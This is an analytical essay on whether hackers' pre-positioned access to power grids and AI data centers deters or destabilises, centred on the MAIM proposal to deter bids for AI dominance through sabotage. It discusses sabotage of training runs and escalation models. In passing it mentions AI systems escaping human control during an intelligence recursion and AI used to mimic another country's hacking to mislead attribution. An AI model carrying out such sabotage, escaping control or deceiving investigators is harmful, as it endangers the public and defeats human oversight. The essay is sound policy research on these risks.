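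Access like Volt Typhoon's would suit calibrated escalation. A government could begin with a small utility and move up to a major port or city, watching Washington's reaction at each step. Cunningham said in a talk on the book that the intrusions "really look like" the cyber doctrine that China's military had been writing about. Kania (2025), reviewing the book in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, also sees long-discussed ideas being put into practice. But she adds that it is unclear whether the access is meant to punish, coerce or deter, even given the reported Chinese remarks linking the hacks to American support for Taiwan.

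China can deter the US without defeating it if the prospect of American blackouts outweighs the case for defending Taiwan. Rosenzweig finds it "far too easy to imagine" that the US would hold back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* also warns that the access "could constrain U.S. decision-making". Both are predictions by Americans about how their own presidents would act, and no crisis has tested them.

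In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham says the key limitation of strategic substitution is uncertainty about whether it works. She also notes that it does nothing to reduce a rival's ability to keep fighting. Chinese analysts have studied Russia's disappointing cyberattacks in Ukraine and wondered whether such attacks can coerce anyone. If Beijing lost confidence in them, it might revisit the option of threatening nuclear first use.

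AI data centers would probably add little to this threat. Most voters would not notice an outage at a site used only to train models. An attack on a large cloud provider would affect more of them, but an ordinary power company is still the better target if the aim is to make a president fear public opinion.

### Sabotage against a bid for AI dominance

Data centers matter far more for MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues begin by arguing that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could speed up all its weapons research and might find ways to neutralize other countries' nuclear forces, for example by locating every missile submarine. Its rivals' survival would then depend on what it chose to do.

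They think a state could get there suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. If this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. A state that started a few months ahead could end up too far ahead for its rivals to catch up.

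Other states would have reason to fear such a project. Its builders could dominate everyone else if they kept control of the AI, and the AI could endanger every country, including the builders' own, if they lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to intervene before the project finishes.

They also think rivals would be able to wreck a bid for dominance. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the owner would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff. A government planning such a bid should therefore expect somebody to wreck it, since it would take only one rival that considered the project an unacceptable risk.

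This could keep the peace if everyone understood it, as the nuclear powers came to understand mutual assured destruction. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, because a country that felt safe behind them might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to agree not to fortify giant data centers, since even a rumor of fortification could look like preparation for a bid. (The same paper urges AI developers to protect their models from thieves. The two recommendations are hard to combine, because a company that shuts out thieves will shut out many saboteurs too.)

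Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that rises from spying to covert tampering, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers, and then attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They want states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects so that they do not have to resort to bombing. They write that some of these cyberattacks could do severe damage with "minimal diplomatic fallout".

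They do not use the term pre-positioned access, but their advice points towards it. A state that wants to be able to stop a defended project at short notice needs to find a way in before it decides to act. Elsewhere in the paper, they class preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers as a technical problem, which has a clear solution. They class defining the thresholds for an attack and signaling intent as "wicked" problems, which do not.

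Critics soon objected that MAIM lacked what had made nuclear deterrence work, namely a victim who could identify the attacker and was sure to be able to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. Sabotage would stop a dangerous project before it could hurt other states, so they would not need to survive a first strike. The state building the project would have reason to hesitate as long as it expected sabotage, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

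This is a good reply, and it explains why planted access suits MAIM better than it suits mutual disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. But the comparison also shows a weakness, because fear of attack did not make Iran abandon the program and the US had to carry the attacks out. Sabotage can still stop a program after the threat of it has failed to deter.

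### What the threat costs a determined racer

The most damaging objection is that sabotage may do too little harm to deter a determined state. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay an AI project rather than end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice tampering and go back to a checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. A delay seems minor to a government that believes it is racing for permanent security. To impose a greater loss, its rivals would have to threaten punishment outside the AI project, which is far more dangerous.

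Abecassis also cites tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race. The US and China players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that this is a limited sample, and players in a game risk nothing by racing on.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reach a similar view in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025). They argue that the owner of a wrecked data center can rebuild it or move the training to another site. This argument is strongest against planted access, since most cyberattacks would only interrupt the training.

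Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation add that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well keep racing and hope to avoid that loss.

How strongly planted access deters a state depends on what the state keeps if it doesn't race. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 points, the ordinary AI industry it would keep by holding back at 1, and the outcome of successful sabotage at 0. The expected value of racing is 10 points times the chance of escaping sabotage, so racing looks better unless sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed. If winning is worth only 3 points, a chance above 67% is enough to deter the government. If holding back leaves it with nothing, as Rehman and his co-authors suppose, only certain sabotage removes the reason to race.

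This leaves out the risks that the AI escapes control or that sabotage leads to war, either of which would make racing less attractive. It also assumes that rivals hold back too. But it shows why the two sides disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten only especially dangerous work, such as an intelligence recursion. A rival that avoided such work could keep its chatbots and most of its research, so it would have something to lose by racing. Abecassis can reply that the prize is so large that sabotage would still have to be nearly certain to make racing a bad bet, and that sabotage which only delays a racer still leaves it with something.

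Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend money on protecting its sites instead of on research, and threats against the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. If it fortified itself and rejected negotiations, others would learn what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja still think few states would race at all costs against such a response. But most of these benefits come from slowing the state down or revealing its plans, so they support a more modest claim than deterrence.

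Two of Rehman's co-authors have since proposed other routes to stability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough that conflict over AI is not worth starting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience is also deterrence by denial, but it deters the would-be saboteur, by persuading them that the attempt will fail. It conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on data centers staying vulnerable.

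### Deciding when to attack

A threat also needs a red line, a point at which the threatened response follows. Nuclear deterrence has an obvious one because a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no such line, because a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line for sabotage at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors with no human involvement. They think sabotage would clearly be justified at that point. Abecassis replies that this line comes dangerously late. Some people think a recursion could run its course before anyone could identify it and respond. AI development would also approach a recursion gradually, because each new model helps researchers a little more than the last. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most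 projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after a recursion begins, which would leave time to act. Neither side can settle this with evidence, since nobody has yet run a full recursion.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state could not carry out its threat until it knew that a rival had crossed the line, and it would need inspections to know that. The only way out he sees is to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and he warns that states would have reason to resist what amounts to blackmail. Access planted in a rival's power grid could be used for this kind of threat, but that would turn a limited dispute over AI into a threat against the public.

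Abecassis would prefer an earlier and more visible line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power. Other states could spot a new chip factory far more easily than a change in how a company conducts research. But countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits, and governments that want them may not agree.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. They point out that American hints at a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack are vague, yet no rival seems eager to test how severe the attack would have to be. States could start with a vague warning and make it clearer in talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage could show where the line was.

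But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear threat, which appeared in the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review, to argue that Washington could deter China from sabotaging American AI. If the threat has protected the American grid, it may also protect the substations that feed AI data centers. To order an attack, a Chinese leader would have to believe that shutting down a data center was worth some risk of nuclear war, and that American leaders would see the attack as limited. The small, quiet attacks that planted access allows are the easiest to order under such a threat, but also the easiest for a racer to tolerate.

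### Delaney's 25%

Delaney's paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), breaks MAIM into three premises and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He treats the US as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, but notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

| Premise | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
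|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the US alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Chinese leaders may not take such predictions seriously |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear retaliation and escalation |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | The US may keep racing, or think China is bluffing |

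Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the delay has already happened once the second premise holds, which has a 42% chance (70% × 60%). The 25% is the chance that China delays American AI and the US then backs down.

The estimate also measures deterrence only indirectly. If the US believed China's threat and never raced, China would have no reason to attack, and the second premise would fail even though deterrence had worked. Delaney notes that the US might choose not to race if it expected attacks, but the three numbers do not account for this. They are best read as a forecast of successful sabotage followed by American concessions.

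Delaney presents the probabilities as personal judgments, and readers of the essay's Substack version offered different ones. One thought it about 90% likely that China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI. Another thought 70% was too high because elderly party leaders would consider the danger outlandish and Chinese technology companies would keep assuring those leaders that they were close behind. Changing the probability of any one premise by 20 points moves the overall estimate by seven or eight points, so the estimate is useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

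### Cyberattacks or missiles

Delaney's second premise covers everything from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the US that would destroy electronics across the country. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more extreme options, which are also the most likely to cause a six-month delay. Without a breakdown of the 60%, it is hard to tell how much comes from cyberattacks.

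The reader who was more confident than Delaney about China's fears put the chance of low-level sabotage at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%. But these are his estimates of whether China would try, and he doubted that low-level attacks would slow the US much. If China relied only on cyberattacks, and these caused a six-month delay one time in five, Delaney's 25% would fall to about 8%. The one in five is illustrative, but a much higher figure is hard to justify, because a single cyberattack would probably cause that long a delay only if it broke heavy equipment at a company with nowhere else to train.

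A long campaign might do better than a single attack. If repeated sabotage slowed American AI development by a quarter for two years, the US would end up six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and the attackers would not have to destroy any power transformers. This would look much like the tabletop exercises, in which both sides kept working at a slower pace. But the intruders would need to keep finding new ways in, because each attack would give defenders another chance to discover the old ones, and an AI company that lost a quarter of its progress would search very hard for them.

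Missiles could destroy a data center, but a threat to use them is harder to believe. Delaney points out that the US apparently could not tell whether the long-range missiles China would need were carrying conventional or nuclear warheads. Still, Iran has hit Amazon data centers with missiles, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026). The article mainly covers a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the US should do if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. Stokes considers sabotage and cyberattack less likely to provoke large-scale retaliation than bombing, which he treats as the last and most dangerous option.

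Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. That is plausible if the aim is to show displeasure or delay a rival by a few weeks. To do more against a company that can move its training to another site, cyberattacks would have to spoil the training itself or reach several sites at once, and there is no public evidence that any state has that kind of access. If China had only cyberattacks, the US would also have less reason to back down, so Delaney's third premise would be weaker as well as the second. Planted access may therefore deter a bid for AI dominance mainly as a believable first step towards missiles, even though it is meant to make bombing unnecessary.

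## The case that planted access makes crises more dangerous

Leaders in a crisis must decide quickly and with poor information, and planted access can leave them with even less time and more to misunderstand. Defenders who find an intruder have to guess what the intruder came for, and the state that planted the access has to decide whether to use it before the defenders remove it. No war is publicly known to have started this way, so the argument depends on how leaders would probably reason if the US and China, the two leading AI powers, came close to fighting.

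### Spying or preparing to attack

Suppose China has blockaded Taiwan, and an American AI company, searching its systems harder than usual, finds Chinese hackers in the network it uses to train models. They got in 14 months ago and have an administrator's password. They may have come to steal the models, to learn how close the company is to superintelligence, or to wait for an order to erase its checkpoints. The president's advisers cannot tell him which. He assumes the hackers were preparing sabotage and orders a cyberattack on the unit he thinks is responsible. Leaders in Beijing, who know the hackers were only spying, conclude that the US has started a war.

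*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that a government that finds another state in its networks has little reason to believe the intruder's motives are defensive, because the intruder could use the same access to do damage. States can build a missile at home, but to disrupt a particular network they usually have to break in long beforehand and study it. They also break into networks for defense. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA got into computers Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims and future targets were. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at Sony and the oil company Saudi Aramco needed no more access than a defensive spy would.

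Each side's precautions can alarm the other. According to an article in Defense One (2017), Russia would probably see implants in its networks as an offensive operation and take "defensive" measures that would threaten the US.

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, examined how planted access could make a crisis between the US and China more dangerous. Defenders can look for clues to an intruder's purpose, such as when the intruder broke in or whether it has begun to communicate more with the code it left behind. But more communication may only mean more spying, and an attack could come without any such sign. An intruder's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began with espionage and only later decided to attack.

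Leaders who find an intruder may strike first if they expect an imminent attack, or treat the discovery as one more reason to fight if they already have others. They may also decide that the threat is bluster, or that it is serious but war would be worse. Buchanan and Cunningham concluded only that the risk of unintended escalation "cannot be dismissed". The American government recognized in its official policy at the time that a rival could mistake spying for preparation to attack. The Chinese writers they studied acknowledged that the two are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss how this could lead to war. The two governments also had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents.

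The dilemma is different when the network belongs to an AI company. American agencies inferred that Volt Typhoon was preparing sabotage partly because a small water utility has so little worth stealing. An AI company has valuable secrets, so defenders learn almost nothing about hackers' purpose from finding them there. That could be reassuring, since spying is the obvious explanation, as officials concluded when Chinese hackers breached three national laboratories.

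Hackers in a data center's cooling or power controls would look more threatening, but even they might be spies. A site's electricity use gives a rough idea of how hard its chips are working, and a rival trying to learn whether a huge training run had begun might well want those readings.

### Using access before losing it

A state that loses its access in a crisis probably can't get it back in time. Buchanan and Cunningham think it is almost certainly too late to start preparing a complex cyberattack once a crisis has begun. They add that access to one network is often useless against another.

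Planted access could make a crisis more dangerous if American hackers had access to the cooling controls of a large Chinese AI data center during a naval standoff in the South China Sea. Engineers at the site begin changing passwords and replacing the remote-login equipment. The hackers tell their commanders they will lose access within days. Neither government wants a war, but the commanders think one is coming, and they urge the president to shut down the cooling while he still can.

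A simple model, made for this text as an illustration with invented numbers, helps to show how strong this use-it-or-lose-it pressure is. The holder can use the access now or wait to see whether war comes. The model has four quantities:

- w is the chance that war comes anyway.
- s is the chance that the access survives until then.
- V is the value of the access in a war.
- K is the net cost of causing a war that would not otherwise have come, after counting whatever the access contributes to fighting it.

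If the holder uses the access now, it gains V if war was coming anyway and loses K if it was not. On average, that is worth wV − (1 − w)K. Waiting is worth wsV, because the access helps only if war comes and the defenders haven't removed it. Using it now is better when:

w > K / (K + V(1 − s))

The table sets K at 100.

| Value of the access in war (V) | Chance that it survives (s) | Early use pays if the chance of war is above |
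|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 71% |

When an unnecessary war would do ten times as much harm as the access is worth, the threat of eviction makes little difference. Even a holder certain to lose the access should wait unless it is 91% sure of war. The pressure to act is serious only when the access is both very valuable and likely to disappear. A frightened leader could easily overestimate the chance of war and put it above 71%.

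The model probably overstates the temptation because it assumes sabotage is worth as much before a war as during it. Crews can often restore power or cooling within hours or days, and the victim would then be on guard. If early use is worth only half of V, a state never gains by acting early while its access has at least an even chance of surviving. A state with footholds in dozens of networks would also lose less if defenders removed it from one.

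But the model leaves out the victim's reactions. Defenders who fear early use will search harder, which lowers s. Their government may consider striking first, which raises w. Both changes give the holder more reason to act. The model also assumes that whoever makes the decision cares about the consequences of a war. An officer who has spent years getting into a network may care more about losing that access. China's leaders reduced that danger when they tightened control over the military's hackers.

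### Mistaking an accident for sabotage

On 28 April 2025, a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. The Spanish grid operator soon said it had found no sign of a cyberattack, but the government took seven weeks to publish its finding that voltage problems had caused the blackout. Spain could safely wait because it was not in a confrontation with a country that had threatened its grid.

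Suppose Chinese engineers find American hackers in a local utility's systems and think they have removed them. A year later, Washington demands that China stop a large training run, and three days after that a transformer catches fire at the data center. The fire is an accident, but Beijing might find it harder to wait to learn the cause. It blames the hackers and cuts the power to an American data center in return. The Americans, who know they did nothing, see an unprovoked attack. The access that the engineers discovered makes this mistake more likely, because investigators have a suspect before they find a cause.

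Governments can also blame the wrong country for a real intrusion. In February 1998, while the US was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers got into American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two California teenagers and a young Israeli. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make such mistakes more common by imitating another country's coding style and patterns of communication. Participants in a RAND exercise about a crisis of this kind wanted rapid AI and cyber analysis to be ready beforehand (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

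A victim that wants to retaliate for sabotage needs someone to blame, even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, attribution may not matter to a state deciding whether to race. Russia could sabotage an American training run and leave China to take the blame, especially if China had publicly threatened to do the same.

Most failures would not cause this kind of alarm, because engineers are used to large training runs stopping for ordinary reasons. A government would probably suspect sabotage only if an outage was unusually long or badly timed. Investigators could eventually work out why a power transformer burned, because the fire leaves physical evidence. Tampering is harder to rule out when a model performs badly, even if the developer finds no sign of it.

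### Harm that spreads beyond the data center

During a crisis, China might send a limited warning by cutting power to one AI data center in Virginia. Its hackers open the breakers at a substation. Dozens of nearby data centers react to the disturbance by switching to backup power, so demand on the grid falls sharply. The voltage rises until protective equipment disconnects other lines, and hospitals and a naval base lose power. China meant to take a small, reversible step against one company, but the American president sees an attack on the armed forces.

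Parts of this sequence have happened separately. Data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power together in 2024, and in Spain excess voltage caused generators to disconnect one after another. The loss of one substation would be unlikely to set off both, because American operators run the grid so that it can withstand the loss of any single large component. An attack on several AI sites at once would be harder to contain.

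Hackers can also cause an outage by accident. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, lists accidental disruption among the dangers, since breaking a network can be easier than spying on it. Old industrial controllers sometimes crash when another computer scans them. An intruder who was only mapping a cooling system could shut it down by mistake, and the victim would have good reason to think it was deliberate.

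The best-known case of a cyberattack spreading out of control is NotPetya, malware that Russian hackers released in Ukraine in 2017. It reached companies around the world, and Buchanan and Cunningham cite reports of more than $10 billion in damage. But NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine, while Volt Typhoon's operators mostly work by hand. If they sabotaged a data center, the harm would be more likely to spread through equipment or administrators shared with other customers.

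Buchanan and Cunningham note that attackers can limit unintended damage better if they understand the target network well. But a state that wants to cut off a data center without blacking out a hospital then has to study the grid for longer and map the hospital's power supply too. Defenders who found its hackers mapping that supply would probably conclude that they were preparing to attack the hospital.

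### Judging a rival's progress

A government may fear that its rival is months away from an unbeatable lead in AI and have no reliable way to check. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that this uncertainty could lead to two kinds of mistake under MAIM. The US might see China stockpiling chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design, and China might get superintelligence first.

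Spies can count chips and data centers, but Arnold points out that a better algorithm may matter as much and is harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed using much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, and spies would have to watch many companies at many sites. The spying could raise tensions, because spies who break in to check on a project can also steal its research.

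Arnold thinks these uncertainties could cause a spiral in which each government considers attacking first because it fears an attack from a rival that thinks it is close to superintelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from another RAND exercise, where participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response.

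Rehman and his two RAND co-authors had made a related argument about premature attacks. They wrote that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". One of them, Mazarr, doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

The use-it-or-lose-it model can be applied here by redefining its quantities. Let w be the chance that a rival's project would lead to dominance, V the harm that sabotage would prevent, K the harm done by sabotaging a harmless project, and s the chance that the access still works when the evidence becomes clear. Suppose a government thinks domination would be ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, so V is 1,000 and K is 100. If s is 20%, sabotaging now is better than waiting, by this model, once w exceeds 11%, so the government would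 have reason to attack a project that was probably harmless.

But V counts only the harm that sabotage would prevent. If a cyberattack delayed the project by a week, V might be 10 instead of 1,000, and the threshold would rise to 93%. Leaders are therefore tempted to attack on weak evidence only if they believe that the danger is enormous and that their access can stop it. Most cyberattacks would do much less, but leaders who had never tried to sabotage a giant training run might overestimate what their hackers could achieve.

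Mazarr also doubts that there will be one decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would give one country complete control. He does not think American or Chinese leaders currently expect such a moment either, but he acknowledges that their perceptions matter as much as the reality. If they came to believe that a sudden leap was near, they might attack even if they were wrong.

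Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to analyze the AI race between the US and China. In his simplest model, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. The possibility of decisive new weapons or preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation can become worthwhile once he includes dangers the countries share, such as losing control of AI. These results depend on the payoffs he assumes, so they show how a sabotage contest could arise but not how likely it is.

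Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. Russia, for example, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. They also point out that military hackers already have the job of preparing to disrupt rivals' technology, and need little reason to include AI data centers. They argue that since states will prepare sabotage anyway, talks and inspections would make those preparations less dangerous.

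Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also blame the race for much of the danger, because it gives countries a reason to attack before a rival gets AGI and leaves less time to calm crises or negotiate. They add that AI could shorten the time for military decisions, so leaders might not have time to use a hotline. They conclude that states should avoid racing and seek cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

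Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing about fear of a rival's AI, which would exist even if no state had hacked another. It is less convincing about misread intrusions and the pressure to use access before it disappears. Those dangers come from the access itself, and MAIM gives states a reason to plant more of it. The inspections Hendrycks and Khoja propose could still help, because a government that could inspect a data center would have less need to hack it.

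### Sabotage in place of bombing

A frightened government without planted access may do nothing, but it may also fire missiles. With access, it could choose a cyberattack as a less violent option. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute. According to press reports, the US instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computer systems, and the confrontation did not become a war.

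A government alarmed by a rival's training run could shut down the data center's cooling for two days. The chips would survive, nobody would need to die, and the two governments would have time to talk. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* discusses reversible cyber operations as a tool of crisis bargaining, but also considers how unpredictable their effects may be.

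*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, a book by Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, argues more broadly that cyber operations rarely cause serious escalation and sometimes help calm a crisis. The Lonergans argue that cyberattacks are poor tools for quickly raising pressure on a rival because they rely on secrecy, are technically difficult and usually do limited damage. Buchanan and Cunningham acknowledge that studies based on past conflicts, surveys and simulations have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. But they found no military crisis between great powers in the previous two decades that could test this, and they doubt that surveys and simulations with American participants can reproduce one.

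The Lonergans consider escalation more plausible when a cyberattack appears to affect a country's ability to fight. A short interruption at a chatbot company probably would not have that effect, but shutting down an AI project for six months might, particularly if the armed forces relied on models running in the same data center. The reassuring evidence therefore applies best to minor sabotage that would do little to stop a bid for AI dominance.

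Leaders who believe that cyberattacks are safe also have more reason to use them early. The use-it-or-lose-it model assumes that early use always causes a war. With V at 10 and s at 0.2, the holder should wait unless the chance of war if it waits is above 93%. If the holder thinks that sabotage has a one-in-five chance of starting a war, and that it would lose nothing if no war followed, the threshold falls to 71%.

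## The case that planted access leads rivals to plant their own

A government that finds a rival's planted access in its power grid can remove it, but the rival loses little and can try again. Planting its own access would let the government retaliate and give it something to trade in negotiations or use in a war. It has to decide early because a crisis leaves too little time to start. Each side may therefore plant more access in response to the other's. If so, a state that got into its rival's AI data centers should expect the rival to try to get into its own.

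### The United States and Russia

The best publicly documented case of two rivals inside each other's infrastructure is that of the US and Russia. In March 2018 the Trump administration blamed the Russian government for hacking American energy infrastructure, which the law firm Hunton called an unprecedented step. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*, Russian government hackers had targeted energy, nuclear, water, aviation and manufacturing organizations since at least March 2016.

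The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes charges, unsealed in March 2022, against three officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency. Between 2012 and 2014, they allegedly hid malware in software updates for industrial control systems, and it reached more than 17,000 devices in the US and elsewhere. They then allegedly narrowed their targets, sending deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and other organizations, and got into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas. That network had no direct connection to the plant's control equipment.

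Prosecutors said the access would have let Russia damage the systems "at a future time of its choosing". These are one government's allegations, though private security companies had tracked the same group for years under names such as Dragonfly and Energetic Bear.

The evidence for American access is thinner. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the US had put potentially crippling malware inside Russia's grid. Its sources were unnamed current and former officials, according to the reprint in NZ Herald. They said the US had kept reconnaissance probes in the grid's control systems since at least 2012, but had now gone further and acted more aggressively. Some called this a signal to Moscow, while others said it was preparation in case President Putin became more aggressive. Officials also feared that Russia might cause selective blackouts during the 2020 election, and said they needed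 a deterrent.

Neither government confirmed the story. Trump called it "a virtual act of treason", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump calls newspaper report on Russia power grid hacking by US ‘treason’* (2019), and said it was untrue. The Kremlin said the report showed that a cyberwar was possible in theory, according to Reuters' *Kremlin Says Report on Alleged U.S. Power Grid Incursion Is Worrying* (2019). But the National Security Council had told the newspaper behind the story that it had no security concerns about the details, which suggests that some officials wanted Russia to know.

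Neither country is publicly known to have used this access against the other. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) note in *A Tale of Two Typhoons* that many feared Russia would do so when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but apparently it did not. Mutual fear may explain this, or the US and Russia may have had little reason to cause a blackout because they never fought each other directly. The access may also have stopped working, because the US government published technical details in 2018 to help companies find the intruders.

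Russia has been less restrained elsewhere. On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, reported in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the intruders had been inside the heating plant's network for a long time and had stolen sensitive operational information. They then tried to erase its computers, but security software stopped them. Operators lost remote control of the wind and solar farms, which kept generating power. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in August that the attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant in December 2025.

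CERT Polska linked the attack to Dragonfly, the group in the American charges, and called it the first destructive act publicly attributed to that group. If CERT Polska is right, hackers who never caused a known blackout in the US have tried to sabotage a heating plant in an allied country. Perhaps Moscow feared retaliation from Poland less than from the US. But the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a different Russian group (The Hacker News (2026)).

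### Whether the access was a response

The two sides' accusations came 15 months apart, but their dates don't show who started it or whether the American operation was a reply to the Russian one. By these accounts, each country was inside the other's energy systems by 2012. In *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid*, Lin (2019) also questions whether the US gained its capabilities in June 2019 or only began to talk about them then.

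The officials' own account better supports the idea that planting access leads rivals to plant their own. They told the Times that President Obama had been reluctant to answer Russian hacking in kind, partly because he feared that American infrastructure was more vulnerable than Russia's. After Russia interfered in the 2016 election and broke into the American grid, his administration decided that it had been too passive, and Obama secretly ordered some kind of action inside the Russian grid to send a message. So American leaders did respond to Russian access by stepping up their own, but only after several years and Russia's election interference, which was unrelated to the grid.

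In 2018 Congress passed a law that let the defense secretary authorize clandestine cyber operations without special presidential approval, so the next escalation needed less high-level attention. Two administration officials believed nobody had briefed Trump in any detail about the code in Russia's grid. Military commanders may therefore match a rival's access as a routine precaution, without a president weighing whether this would make the country safer.

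CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the European Union's cybersecurity team, predicted that attackers would respond to the news by trying harder to get into power grids. No public evidence shows whether Russia did. Its hackers were already probing American energy companies before the news appeared, so later break-ins would be weak evidence that the news prompted them.

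States also plant access for reasons that have little to do with matching a rival. Early in Obama's presidency, the US drew up a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and parts of its power grid if talks over its nuclear program failed and fighting broke out. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) bases its account on a documentary film and interviews with military and intelligence officials. The plan would have given Obama an option short of full-scale war, and the US shelved it after the 2015 nuclear deal.

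The U.S. plan for a major cyberattack on Iran if diplomacy failed involved thousands of people at one point, according to Stabroek News' *U.S. planned major cyber attack on Iran if diplomacy failed*. It called for spending tens of millions of dollars and placing electronic devices in Iranian networks. American intelligence agencies separately planned a covert cyberattack on Fordo, a uranium enrichment site inside a mountain. The Fordo plan closely parallels MAIM because it aimed to sabotage a project that could shift the balance of power and was hard to bomb. The prospect of war over Iran's nuclear program was reason enough for both plans, regardless of what Iranian hackers were doing.

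In Cunningham's account, China's military took up cyberattacks to make up for weak conventional forces. American hacking may have added to Beijing's interest, but China would have had that motive without it.

### What China says about the United States

China's government accuses the US of similar intrusions. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry claimed that the NSA exploited a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal information from employees in 2022, and that it used 42 types of cyberattack weapon against the center's networks (Fortune, 2025). The ministry also alleged attempts in 2023 and 2024 to get into a ground-based timing system, according to TechInformed.

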